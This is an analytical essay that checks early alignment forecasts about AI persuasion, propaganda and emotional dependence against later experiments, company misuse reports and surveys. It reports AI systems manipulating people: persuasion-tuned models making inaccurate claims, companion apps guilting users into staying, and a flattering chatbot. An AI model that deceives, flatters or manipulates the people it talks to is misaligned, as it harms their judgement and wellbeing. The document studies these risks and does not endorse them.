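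The models in these experiments won mostly by having more to say, which is nearly the reverse of what Barnes expected. She guessed that persuading most people would depend mainly on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and fake empathy, with little need for careful argument. Yudkowsky and Bostrom also imagined an AI that understood its target's psychology extremely well.

Many of the models' claims were inaccurate. Overall, 81 per cent passed an automated accuracy check, but the facts-and-evidence instruction cut the share for the later GPT-4o from 78 to 62 per cent. The training that made this version more persuasive than the older one also made its claims about 12.5 percentage points less accurate. The researchers estimated that a model with everything tuned for persuasion would move people by 16 points on average, and by 26 if they initially disagreed, but that nearly 30 per cent of its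 claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. It seems more likely that models make false claims because they run out of accurate ones when pressed for more and more facts. These claims still matter, because users receive them along with the true ones.

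### Against champions and professionals

None of this shows that AI can beat skilled persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested that in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using a similar method and ten British policy questions. Their models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recruited members of the public, the best performers from a three-week persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the questions, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

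| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row shows results after debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by about a point, which may have been chance. When the researchers estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, none was above the AI's average.

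The AI normally wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups, human and AI, the number of such claims predicted persuasiveness very well.

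It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the coached debaters matched an AI that made 12 checkable claims per conversation while making only four or five themselves. They must have been doing something else well. The result for the slowed AI also helps explain Salvi's debates, where GPT-4 had to be brief and, without personal details, was not clearly better than ordinary people.

Two features of the experiment favoured the AI. The humans could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as a professional with good notes might. Everyone was also writing to a stranger, so a canvasser's voice and face were no help, and a friend, a doctor or a good salesman might do better.

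The results don't fit well with Mercier's theory of vigilance. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of false claims they had heard, and they felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones. Vigilance may work better over time, as people check claims and learn whom to trust, but these participants had about 14 minutes and no way of knowing whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

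### From opinions to actions

People can change their answer on a questionnaire without acting on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used real petitions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

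There was no detectable correlation between how much the conversations changed opinions and how many signatures they produced. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing the most, by 24 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

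So the AI often got sympathisers to do something they hadn't got round to. That is useful to a campaign, and it fits Mercier's view that persuasion works best on people who are already inclined to agree. It is very different from persuading a gatekeeper to release an AI they firmly intended to keep confined.

In the 2026 comparison with experts, the canvassers also asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence, three times as much. But giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy. No experiment of this kind has tried to persuade people to make a significant sacrifice, and one that did would raise obvious ethical problems.

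### How quickly it fades

In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the comparison with experts again in September 2026, mostly about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to Claude about Save the Children were no longer detectably more generous after four and a half months.

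The AI retained at least as large a share of its initial effect as the human persuaders did. This suggests that it did more than swamp people with text, because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last. But its lead over the human persuaders shrank from more than five points to 1.5.

This makes Barnes's point about coming back before the effect wears off more important. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40 per cent of any shift survives a month. If the person talks to the same AI every month and the shifts add up, the total after each conversation goes from 10 to 14 to 15.6 and levels off near 16.7 (10 divided by 0.6), about two-thirds more than a single conversation achieves. For daily conversations, the same calculation gives more than 300 points on a 100-point scale, so shifts can't keep adding up like that. How far they do add up is still unknown,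 and it matters more for people who talk to a chatbot every day than anything measured in a single session.

### Better than experts, but not irresistible

The warning was that AI would become more persuasive than people and that people would be unable to resist it. The first claim is now true of short written conversations with strangers. Anyone who used the evolutionary argument to predict that machines would struggle to match good human persuaders was wrong, at least about such conversations.

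The second claim has little support. After talking to the AI, 48 per cent of a policy's opponents supported it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent in the human groups. That is a large share, but the debaters had picked policies they expected to argue well, and about half of the opponents did not change sides. When the topic was a presidential election, on which people had more settled loyalties, the shift was two or three points.

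These experiments also did not carry out Barnes's test. Their participants had not been told to expect lies, and the researchers measured opinions on one issue instead of asking whom people would trust next week. There is some indirect evidence that a warning would not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and the banner warning of flattery had little effect on people's judgement of their own quarrels. But trusting a source above all others goes much further than being slow to discount its messages. Barnes's 15 per cent estimate remains untested, and because it already treated the outcome as unlikely but possible, neither result would count strongly against it.

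### Persuasion in the laboratories' safety rules

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk. Its first Preparedness Framework, a set of rules from December 2023 for deciding whether a model is safe to release, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. The highest of its four levels described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, much like the AI in the box. The level below described a model with the persuasive power of a major election campaign or news outlet. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still reached either level with safeguards in place.

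In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category, the change that Georgetown Law criticised. OpenAI had decided to reserve the framework for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and said that persuasion did not fit. It would instead address persuasion through its rules against political manipulation and by investigating misuse of its products. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own Frontier Safety Framework. It set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

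OpenAI's decision is defensible on its own terms. Nothing in the experiments suggests that a conversation that moves someone by 13 points, and by 2 points ten months later, could cause thousands of deaths. But removing the category also removed a reason to measure persuasion before every release, and the two versions of GPT-4o show why such measurement is useful. The more persuasive and less accurate version dates from 27 March 2025, less than three weeks before OpenAI dropped the category. There is no sign that OpenAI intended the increase in persuasiveness, which seems to have been a side effect of an ordinary update, and it was outside researchers who found it. Models that outperform professional canvassers and champion debaters would also arguably have qualified for the second-highest level of the old scale.

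Neither company's rules cover the small open model that became as persuasive as GPT-4o with some extra training. That training relied mainly on conversations labeled with how much each had changed someone's mind. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that supported this research, does not share the transcripts with outsiders, partly because people could use them to train more persuasive models.

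## Propaganda and the loss of a shared reality

Some alignment writers worried more about what persuasive AI would do to whole societies than about it persuading individuals. They feared that governments, parties and movements would use it to write and target their messages, and that the public would lose the shared facts people need to argue with one another.

In a list of unusual AI disasters, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on LessWrong since its early years, gave the most extreme version of this warning: "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane." Dai also imagined software that would produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience, so that nobody could join a discussion without risking their values. Any chatbot will now write arguments tailored to a conclusion and an audience, though probably not the most convincing ones possible,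 and people still join discussions online.

### Tools for strengthening ideologies

Kokotajlo quoted both of Dai's remarks at the start of *Persuasion Tools* in November 2020, and then argued for something milder. Of the six kinds of tool he described, four bear on propaganda:

- analysers, which test messages on samples of people and use the results to shape new ones, as campaigns already do with focus groups
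- feeders, the recommendation and search algorithms that choose what people see
- chatbots that companies build to hold the attention of millions of users, and that someone could then retrain to promote a government or an ideology
- coaches, which read a conversation and advise a human on how to win the other person over

The remaining two were drugs that make people suggestible and inputs that make another AI switch sides.

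He expected these tools to become powerful before AI could do most other things, because persuading people doesn't require general intelligence and language models had made it easy to measure things like a user's ideology. A system in contact with millions of people could also learn from its failures much faster than any earlier propagandist. Even small improvements would matter. If each reader passes a message on to 1.1 people on average instead of one, the audience grows by 10 per cent with each round of sharing and is 6.7 times as large after twenty rounds (1.1 to the power of 20), provided enough people haven't already seen it.

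Movements would use the tools to recruit outsiders and to keep their own members. The largest movements have the most money and data, which produce better tools, and better tools bring in more members. Kokotajlo therefore expected fewer, stronger and more uniform ideologies. One reader replied that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo agreed that he had perhaps been wrong to emphasise the number.

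He also considered the more hopeful possibility that if every side had excellent software for making arguments, the side that was right might win more often. He thought this was possible but unlikely, because two decades of the internet hadn't had that effect. The later experiments in which GPT-4 Turbo talked people out of conspiracy theories give this hope more support than it had in 2020.

Kokotajlo thought even the moderate decline in collective reasoning he expected would be serious, because a society that reasons badly is slower to notice other dangers, including those from AI, and may be more prone to war and revolution. He gave a 5 per cent chance that the problem was more important than alignment.

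### Forecasts with dates

Nine months later, Kokotajlo's story about the years to 2026 was much bleaker. In its account of 2024, organisations are already training very large models to spread propaganda. By 2026, simple propaganda still works by repetition, but with the advanced kind, propagandists "study your audience's reaction and use it as a reward signal", so that the system learns which content moves people towards the approved view.

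In the story, this technology is expensive, so small companies rent Google's models and accept their slant. The internet divides into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Most people stay in one territory and adopt its opinions without noticing. This environment has shaped politicians so much that Western governments can hardly function, and people call it a miracle that the United States isn't in a civil war.

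One reader doubted that the internet could split so quickly. Kokotajlo partly conceded at the time, writing that a complete right-wing internet by 2024 or so was probably too bold a prediction.

He gave numbers in a comment on Barnes's essay of December 2021. He thought Barnes had concentrated too much on exotic possibilities, such as assistants that win people's trust, and described a more mundane future in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective as in 2020. "And all of this happens by 2026," he wrote, with "No exciting chatbots or AI personas". To illustrate, he supposed that in 2020 each weekly hour of partisan content moved a person two percentile points towards its ideology. Someone who watched five hours a week would have moved 10 points at the 2020 rate, and 20 points once propaganda became twice as effective.

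He took this scenario seriously but gave no probability for it, so it is not quite a prediction. He said it could be checked by tracking the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda over time. Without such figures, the best evidence is about who has used AI for propaganda and how many people it reached.

### What the AI companies caught

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert campaigns that used its models. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026), the company rates each campaign's impact from 1 to 6, and few have scored above 1 or 2. A typical campaign gets little genuine attention online and has almost no effect offline.

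OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two exceptions. OpenAI gave a Russian campaign in Latin America a 5. Its operators ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, under the name of an invented director, Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. During protests in Bolivia in May, they also circulated a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company appeared to reveal that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it.

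An Iranian campaign that was rated 4 used seven invented journalists to offer editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of these articles over about 15 months. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, though that figure is an upper limit on its regular audience there, not a count of readers. The operators also produced social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

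The automated part of the Iranian campaign had the least success, and the part that did better depended on persuading human editors. The Russian campaign also relied heavily on people. Local researchers, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, wrote most of the think tank's material. OpenAI said that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. OpenAI's ratings also measure how far a story spread, not how many people believed it. The Bolivian denial shows that officials considered the rumour worth answering, but not that it changed anyone's politics.

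Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) devotes about forty pages to influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common such operations are. Some operators used Claude for clerical work. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) notes that Iranian state propagandists used it to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor of the Moldovan branch of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce articles in bulk.

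The closest known match to the advanced propaganda Kokotajlo described comes from the Chinese company GoLaxy. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked internal documents from the company, which seems to have used AI to build influence operations aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. Researchers discussing the documents on a Lawfare podcast described a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates fake personas. These functions cover the analyser and much of the chatbot from the 2020 list.

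A company's internal documents may exaggerate what its product can do, and profiling people is different from training a system on how their opinions change. Taiwan's 2024 election was reportedly one of the operation's targets, but the results are also hard to interpret. Voters chose Lai Ching-te, the presidential candidate Beijing most opposed, but his party lost its majority in parliament, and either result might have happened without GoLaxy.

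### More articles, not better ones

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than the companies' reports to testing whether AI makes propaganda more effective. It examines a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after the site began using generative AI. The site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. That is a large gain for the propagandist, but the effect per article did not double, as Kokotajlo had imagined it would. The study covers only one site, which used 2023 models.

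Many alarming figures measure only how much propaganda is produced. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites tenfold growth in AI-generated fake news sites, to more than 1,200 by 2024. It also cites a finding that AI-written election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of the cases tested, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to filter it out. But the count of fake news sites includes a site with no visitors on the same terms as one with a million readers.

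Data on what circulated during the 2024 elections are more reassuring. In December of that year, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that AI content on elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, and its fact-checkers could count only the fakes they examined and recognised.

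Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half were not meant to deceive. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. The rest were deceptive, but someone could have made similar content without AI at modest cost.

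This is compatible with the experiments on persuasion, in which a few minutes with a chatbot moved people more than a political advert typically does. Olejnik, a security researcher, points to similar results from the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. The participants in those experiments had agreed to have the conversation, whereas a campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, and its total effect depends on how many it finds. If a conversation moves a voter by three points on a 100-point scale and 2 per cent of voters have one, the average shift across all voters is 0.06 points. The propagandists that OpenAI and Anthropic caught were mostly writing articles, comments and scripts, which don't adapt to the reader.

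A gloomier view is that the main harm is to trust rather than to particular opinions. *War on Minds* (2026), from the Soufan Center, a security research group, argues that generative AI is "hollowing out the information environment", because people who know that anything could be fake stop trusting what is real. If so, counting the people a fake convinced would miss most of the damage. The centre also reports that chatbots occasionally link to websites that belong to foreign influence operations. A propagandist who gets a false story into a chatbot's answers can reach the chatbot's existing users without having to find an audience. The closest item on Kokotajlo's list is the feeder, though he had search engines and news feeds in mind.

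### Cheaper censorship

The forecast that censorship would become a hundred times cheaper was probably right about the technology. Suppose a moderator is paid $20 an hour and checks 200 posts in that time, at a cost of 10 cents a post. A small language model might cost 10 cents per million tokens (words or pieces of words) it reads, so checking a post would cost 0.005 cents if the post and the instructions total 500 tokens. If the model refers one post in a hundred to the moderator, the average cost is about 0.105 cents a post, or about 1/95 of the original cost.

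The evidence is strongest for surveillance, which governments use to find the people they want to silence. Thirty pages of Anthropic's September report deal with it. Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) summarises cases from China, Iran and West Africa that Anthropic shut down between January and July, along with the company's warning that governments increasingly use AI to spy on ethnic minorities and dissidents. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper by political scientists, also predicts that AI will affect politics more by making monitoring and production easier for weaker actors than by changing minds. Kokotajlo's story includes censorship everywhere but gives surveillance little attention.

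In Western countries, falling costs didn't lead to the censorship Kokotajlo expected. He noticed this fairly early. In a later comment on his story, he wrote that he had been "mostly wrong" about the pace of censorship because he had reasoned from what language models would make possible without knowing much about what social media companies were doing.

Two of his four territories resemble parts of the internet of 2026, but neither needed AI to form. China's internet was already largely separate when he wrote. Russia's became more so in 2022, when the government blocked Facebook and Instagram after invading Ukraine. The split within the West, the new part of his prediction, has only partly happened.

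### "I think I basically missed this"

In 2026, Collier asked Kokotajlo about the wave of AI propaganda in Kokotajlo's story. He said it had happened, but not to the extent he had feared.

His usual explanation had been that governments, companies and political parties were slower to use the technology "for evil purposes" than he expected. He told Collier he was no longer sure of this, and the companies' reports give him reason to doubt it. By 2026, Russian and Iranian operators were using ordinary commercial chatbots for much of their daily work, but most such campaigns still reached hardly anyone.

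He also suggested that he had extrapolated from the politics of 2021. Many technology companies were then openly on the left and moderated political speech, so he expected that they would use AI to moderate it more effectively and that conservatives would leave in response. Instead, moderation became unfashionable, and some of the companies moved towards Donald Trump. This is a good explanation of why the Western internet didn't divide as he predicted, but it doesn't apply to foreign propaganda, which never depended on the companies' approval.

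People's limited attention is a better explanation for that. They can already find more political argument than they could ever read, most of it written by humans who believe it. Suppose a man reads ten political posts a day, chosen from the 10,000 that his feed could show him. If AI adds 90,000 more, he still reads ten. The new posts affect him only if the feed shows them in place of the old ones, so they have to be more appealing or better targeted. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* adds that most people will go on consuming little political news whatever AI produces.

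This argument is weaker where material is scarce. Little reliable information was available about the event behind the La Paz water rumour, and a convincing recording could fill the gap for a day or two. The argument also doesn't apply to a chatbot that someone already consults every morning.

Collier proposed that AI companies find it hard to give their models a political slant. Models from different companies tend to give similar answers to controversial questions, apparently because they are trained on similar texts. Elon Musk's company has tried to make its chatbot, Grok, less liberal, with limited success. A Chinese developer told her that even in Chinese models, the Communist Party's views are a crude layer over much the same opinions found in other models.

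Kokotajlo found this plausible but thought it could mislead. He said a company that wanted to win votes would tilt its chatbot so slightly that no single answer would look suspicious, and would judge the tilt by its effect on users. He didn't believe any company was doing this, since nobody had blown the whistle and the companies seemed anxious not to offend either party.

Resistance to slant also affects only the opinions a chatbot offers by default. In the American election experiment, the same kind of model argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump as instructed. A propagandist can ask for the arguments he wants, so resistance to slant can't explain why most covert campaigns reach few people.

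Both of them agreed that it would be hard to train a model on how far it had changed people's minds, because a company rarely learns what its users came to believe. Hackenburg's group solved this by paying people to state their opinions before and after a conversation. So the advanced propaganda in Kokotajlo's story can be built, though its effect so far is modest. The main obstacle is getting honest measurements from people who don't know they are being persuaded. Companies can much more easily measure whether customers come back. Kokotajlo said that someone at OpenAI had told him its product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to keep users and sell them subscription upgrades. That is hearsay, but it describes the same technique used for a commercial aim instead of a political one.

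### Effects nobody has measured

The propaganda may have worked without anyone noticing. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "huge error bars", and that the effect could be as large as he had predicted or close to nothing. The people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, and social media companies share little of what they know. DiResta also treats the effect on public opinion as an open question, although she thinks AI can make campaigns larger and better.

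A real effect could easily go undetected. AI could decide a close election if it raised the effect of propaganda from one percentage point of the vote to two, and one point is the low end of Barnes's range. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that extra point, researchers would need to compare about 39,000 people who had seen the new propaganda with 39,000 similar people who had seen the old kind. They can't make this comparison for a campaign they don't know about. The campaigns that AI companies catch may also be unrepresentative, because a careful operator can run an open model on his own computers, where no company will see it.

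This kind of uncertainty makes some of Kokotajlo's forecasts harder to test than others. The doubled effect in his comment on Barnes could have happened without anyone being able to prove it, although the one propaganda site that researchers have studied closely is slight evidence against it. The gradual decline he expected in 2020 also fits the record, but so does almost anything short of mass insanity, and a decline could have many causes besides AI. His 2021 story is easier to check, because everyone would notice if most people confined themselves to one of four separate internets. In 2026, plenty of left-wing users were still arguing with conservatives on X.

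## Emotional dependence on chatbots

People return to companion chatbots on their own, often every day. Some of the early warnings were about how this habit would affect them, whether or not anyone used it to spread propaganda.

### Barnes's two tests

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes proposed two tests for AI that gains influence through a long relationship. In the companion test, a developer builds an AI persona for one person, who can talk to it as much as they like. Passing requires about an even chance that after some months the person has formed an emotional bond with the AI and wants to continue. The AI must also affect the person's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever controls it must be able to choose those opinions.

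The assistant test starts with a useful assistant that sounds wise and is reliable on everyday matters its user can check. The assistant passes if there is about an even chance that the user starts asking its advice on matters they can't check, and expects it to be more reliable on them than their friends are. The user must also let it filter much of the information they receive, and be unable to switch easily to another product.

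Barnes gave each test a probability of 30 per cent. Like the 15 per cent for highly competent persuasion, this is the chance that such a system would be technically possible, for about $100 million, at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. Barnes's example of such planning was an AI able to do 90 per cent of a chief executive's job. The figures are not estimates of how many people would become attached to a chatbot. Nobody can fully check them until AI can plan this well, because only then will it be clear whether persuasive companions came at least a year earlier.

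Some people have certainly formed the bond that the companion test describes, but the test requires an even chance that a typical person would, which is far more demanding. No published study has given people personas built for them and followed them for months to see whether the personas influenced their opinions as a spouse might. There is a little evidence on the assistant test. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. A sizeable minority, though well under half, said they would ask a chatbot before an adult about their health or body: 12 per cent of all the children, and 27 per cent of those who used AI daily.

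### The scenarios for 2026

Barnes's five-year scenarios are easier to check, because they describe what people, companies and governments would do.

| Version | Barnes's prediction for 2026 | The record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Nearly all teenagers try a companion | 72% of US teenagers in 2025, on a very broad definition; 9% used Character.AI |
| Pessimistic | 30% of young single people use one regularly | No good figure; by early 2025, 31% of young American men and 23% of young women had tried a romantic chatbot |
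| Pessimistic | Companions are free, and marketers pay to have them promote products | Character.AI earned almost half its revenue from advertising, but through ordinary ad networks |
| Pessimistic | Western countries don't ban companions, despite some moral panic | Right for adults, though several US states now regulate them |
| Central | China prohibits romantic and sexual chatbots | Partly right: virtual partners barred for minors, pornographic content for everyone |
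| Optimistic | Democracies bar romantic chatbots from serving under-18s | China did so; the 2025 laws in California and New York did not |
| Optimistic | About 5% of people use romantic chatbots, with some embarrassment | 19% of American adults had tried one by early 2025; regular use is probably much lower |

How many teenagers use AI companions depends on what counts as a companion. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that 72 per cent had used one. According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 52 per cent did so at least a few times a month, and 13 per cent daily. The researchers defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) noted could include ChatGPT and Claude as well as apps such as Replika.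 The researchers told the teenagers to leave out tools that only help with homework or answer questions, but Michael Robb, who led the research, told Education Week (2025) that the result was high enough to make him wonder whether some had confused companions with ordinary chatbots.

The 2026 survey makes that confusion look likely. It found that 71 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 77 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds had ever used any chatbot. If 72 per cent of teenagers had used a companion a year earlier, almost every teenager who had ever talked to a chatbot would have used one as a friend or character. The Pew Research Center found in late 2025 that only 9 per cent of American teenagers used Character.AI, the best-known companion service for that age group.

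What children talk about with AI may be a better measure. In the 2026 survey, 37 per cent of those who used AI, or about a third of all children in the age group, had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of these, or about 8 per cent of all children, sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Most of them were probably talking to a general assistant. Barnes's scenarios treated companions and assistants as separate categories, although companions might do some of an assistant's work. In practice, children seem to have done much of their confiding to products that companies sold for homework and office work.

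The table's figures for adults come from *Counterfeit Connections* (2025), in which Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues surveyed Americans about romantic chatbots. They counted anyone who had ever chatted with one, so the share of young people who do so regularly must be lower, and Barnes's 30 per cent looks too high for romance alone. The optimistic 5 per cent, which Barnes marked with a question mark, could be about right for regular use. The central version, which deserves the most weight, can't be scored on the most important number because it gives no figure for companion use.

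In the survey of children, one in five of those who used AI said that it would be hard to go without it for a month, as did 42 per cent of daily users. Much of this reliance may be practical rather than emotional, since 85 per cent of the users got help from AI with their schoolwork. The figures on loneliness are more relevant to emotional dependence. About 54 per cent of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 per cent of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media acknowledges that lonely children may turn to AI, or that relying on AI may make children lonelier, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

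### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to type, to talk to a neutral voice or to talk to a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned the topic, which was personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever the person liked, making nine groups of about 109 people. At the end, they measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

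Newspapers most often reported the finding that people who used the chatbot longest each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But people chose how long to talk, so this finding has the same weakness as the survey. Lonely people may have talked longer because they had more free time.

The random assignments had smaller and less consistent effects. Voice users seemed to end up less lonely and less dependent than text users, but much of this advantage disappeared among heavy users. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about whatever they liked, but they tended to be less dependent on the chatbot, which counts against the assumption that intimate conversation makes people dependent. After four weeks, participants overall were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less than before. Every group used ChatGPT, so the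 trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

The trial was also much too small to study rare cases. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. A random sample of 981 users would contain one or two of them, too few to visibly change an average. The estimate is rough, because OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the classifier and warned that small changes in the method could alter such low figures considerably. But it may explain why controlled studies find mild effects while reporters keep finding distraught people. Barnes's companion test, which is about typical users, would also miss such people.

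### Less lonely for an evening

AI companions also do some good. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The benefit continued from day to day in a week-long study, and feeling heard explained much of it. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* mentions other research in which even brief exchanges with a chatbot eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older people.

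This seems to conflict with the British experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which a month of daily conversations brought no detectable benefit to mental or social health. Both findings can be true if the relief is real but temporary, like the relief from taking a daily painkiller for a bad knee. Whether that is a problem depends on what else could help the person. An isolated woman of 85 whose friends have died may have few alternatives, but a boy of 15 who has just changed schools has plenty, and an agreeable chatbot could make it easier for him to put off trying them.

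The evidence that chatbots displace other people is weak so far. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a flattering chatbot spent no less time with others. The experiment was short, though, since friendships usually take longer than three weeks to lapse.

### Companions that won't say goodbye

One of Barnes's predictions for 2031 came early. In the central scenario for that year, people discuss banning companion chatbots from holding users' attention in certain ways, such as by making them feel guilty, but no enforceable ban follows. Replika was already making users feel guilty in 2021, so the prediction was mainly about how far the practice would spread and what governments would do.

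For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had a language model hold short conversations with five popular companion apps, including Replika and Character.AI, and then say goodbye. In about 37 per cent of cases, the companion replied with something that could keep a person from leaving. Sometimes it complained that it was too soon to go or that it would feel neglected, and sometimes it hinted at a secret or a photograph. In a few role-play replies, it grabbed the user by the arm. A sixth app, designed for well-being, did none of this, so a company can evidently avoid it.

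The researchers then tried such replies on about 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. In a final experiment, these replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. A company that measured only the length of each conversation would conclude that making users feel guilty worked, even though it might lead to more cancellations some months later.

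The study can't show where the behaviour came from. A company might train a companion to keep people talking longer, or instruct it to be clingy. But a language model playing a devoted girlfriend might produce a tearful goodbye just because the fiction it was trained on has many of them.

Barnes expected that no enforceable ban would follow, but that already looks doubtful. According to Just Security, laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect on 1 January 2027 will forbid certain manipulative tactics towards minors, including messages in which the chatbot acts abandoned. China's rules, in force since July 2026, forbid companies from prolonging conversations to stop users of any age from leaving. Nobody knows yet how strictly these governments will enforce their rules.

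### When the companion disappears

Surveys and short trials show little about how strong an attachment can become. Three abrupt withdrawals show more.

Luka, the company behind Replika, sold subscriptions that allowed erotic role-play. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data because of risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Within days, users in other countries found that their companions now deflected any sexual advance. Many wrote that their partner had turned cold overnight or been replaced by a stranger, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to crisis lines. In late March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

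OpenAI met the same reaction with ChatGPT, which it had never sold as a companion. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model behind the flattery episode of that April, from ChatGPT's menu. One user told Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within about a day. When it withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite users' petitions to keep it, OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could easily be several hundred thousand people, and the figure leaves out anyone who was attached to the model but didn't pay for access.

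The largest withdrawal took place in China in July 2026, when ByteDance and Alibaba ended the companion features of their main chatbots to comply with the new rules. *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who cried for days after losing an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years. Other users tried to revive their companions by uploading old conversations to rival apps, or urged one another to complain to the authorities by phone.

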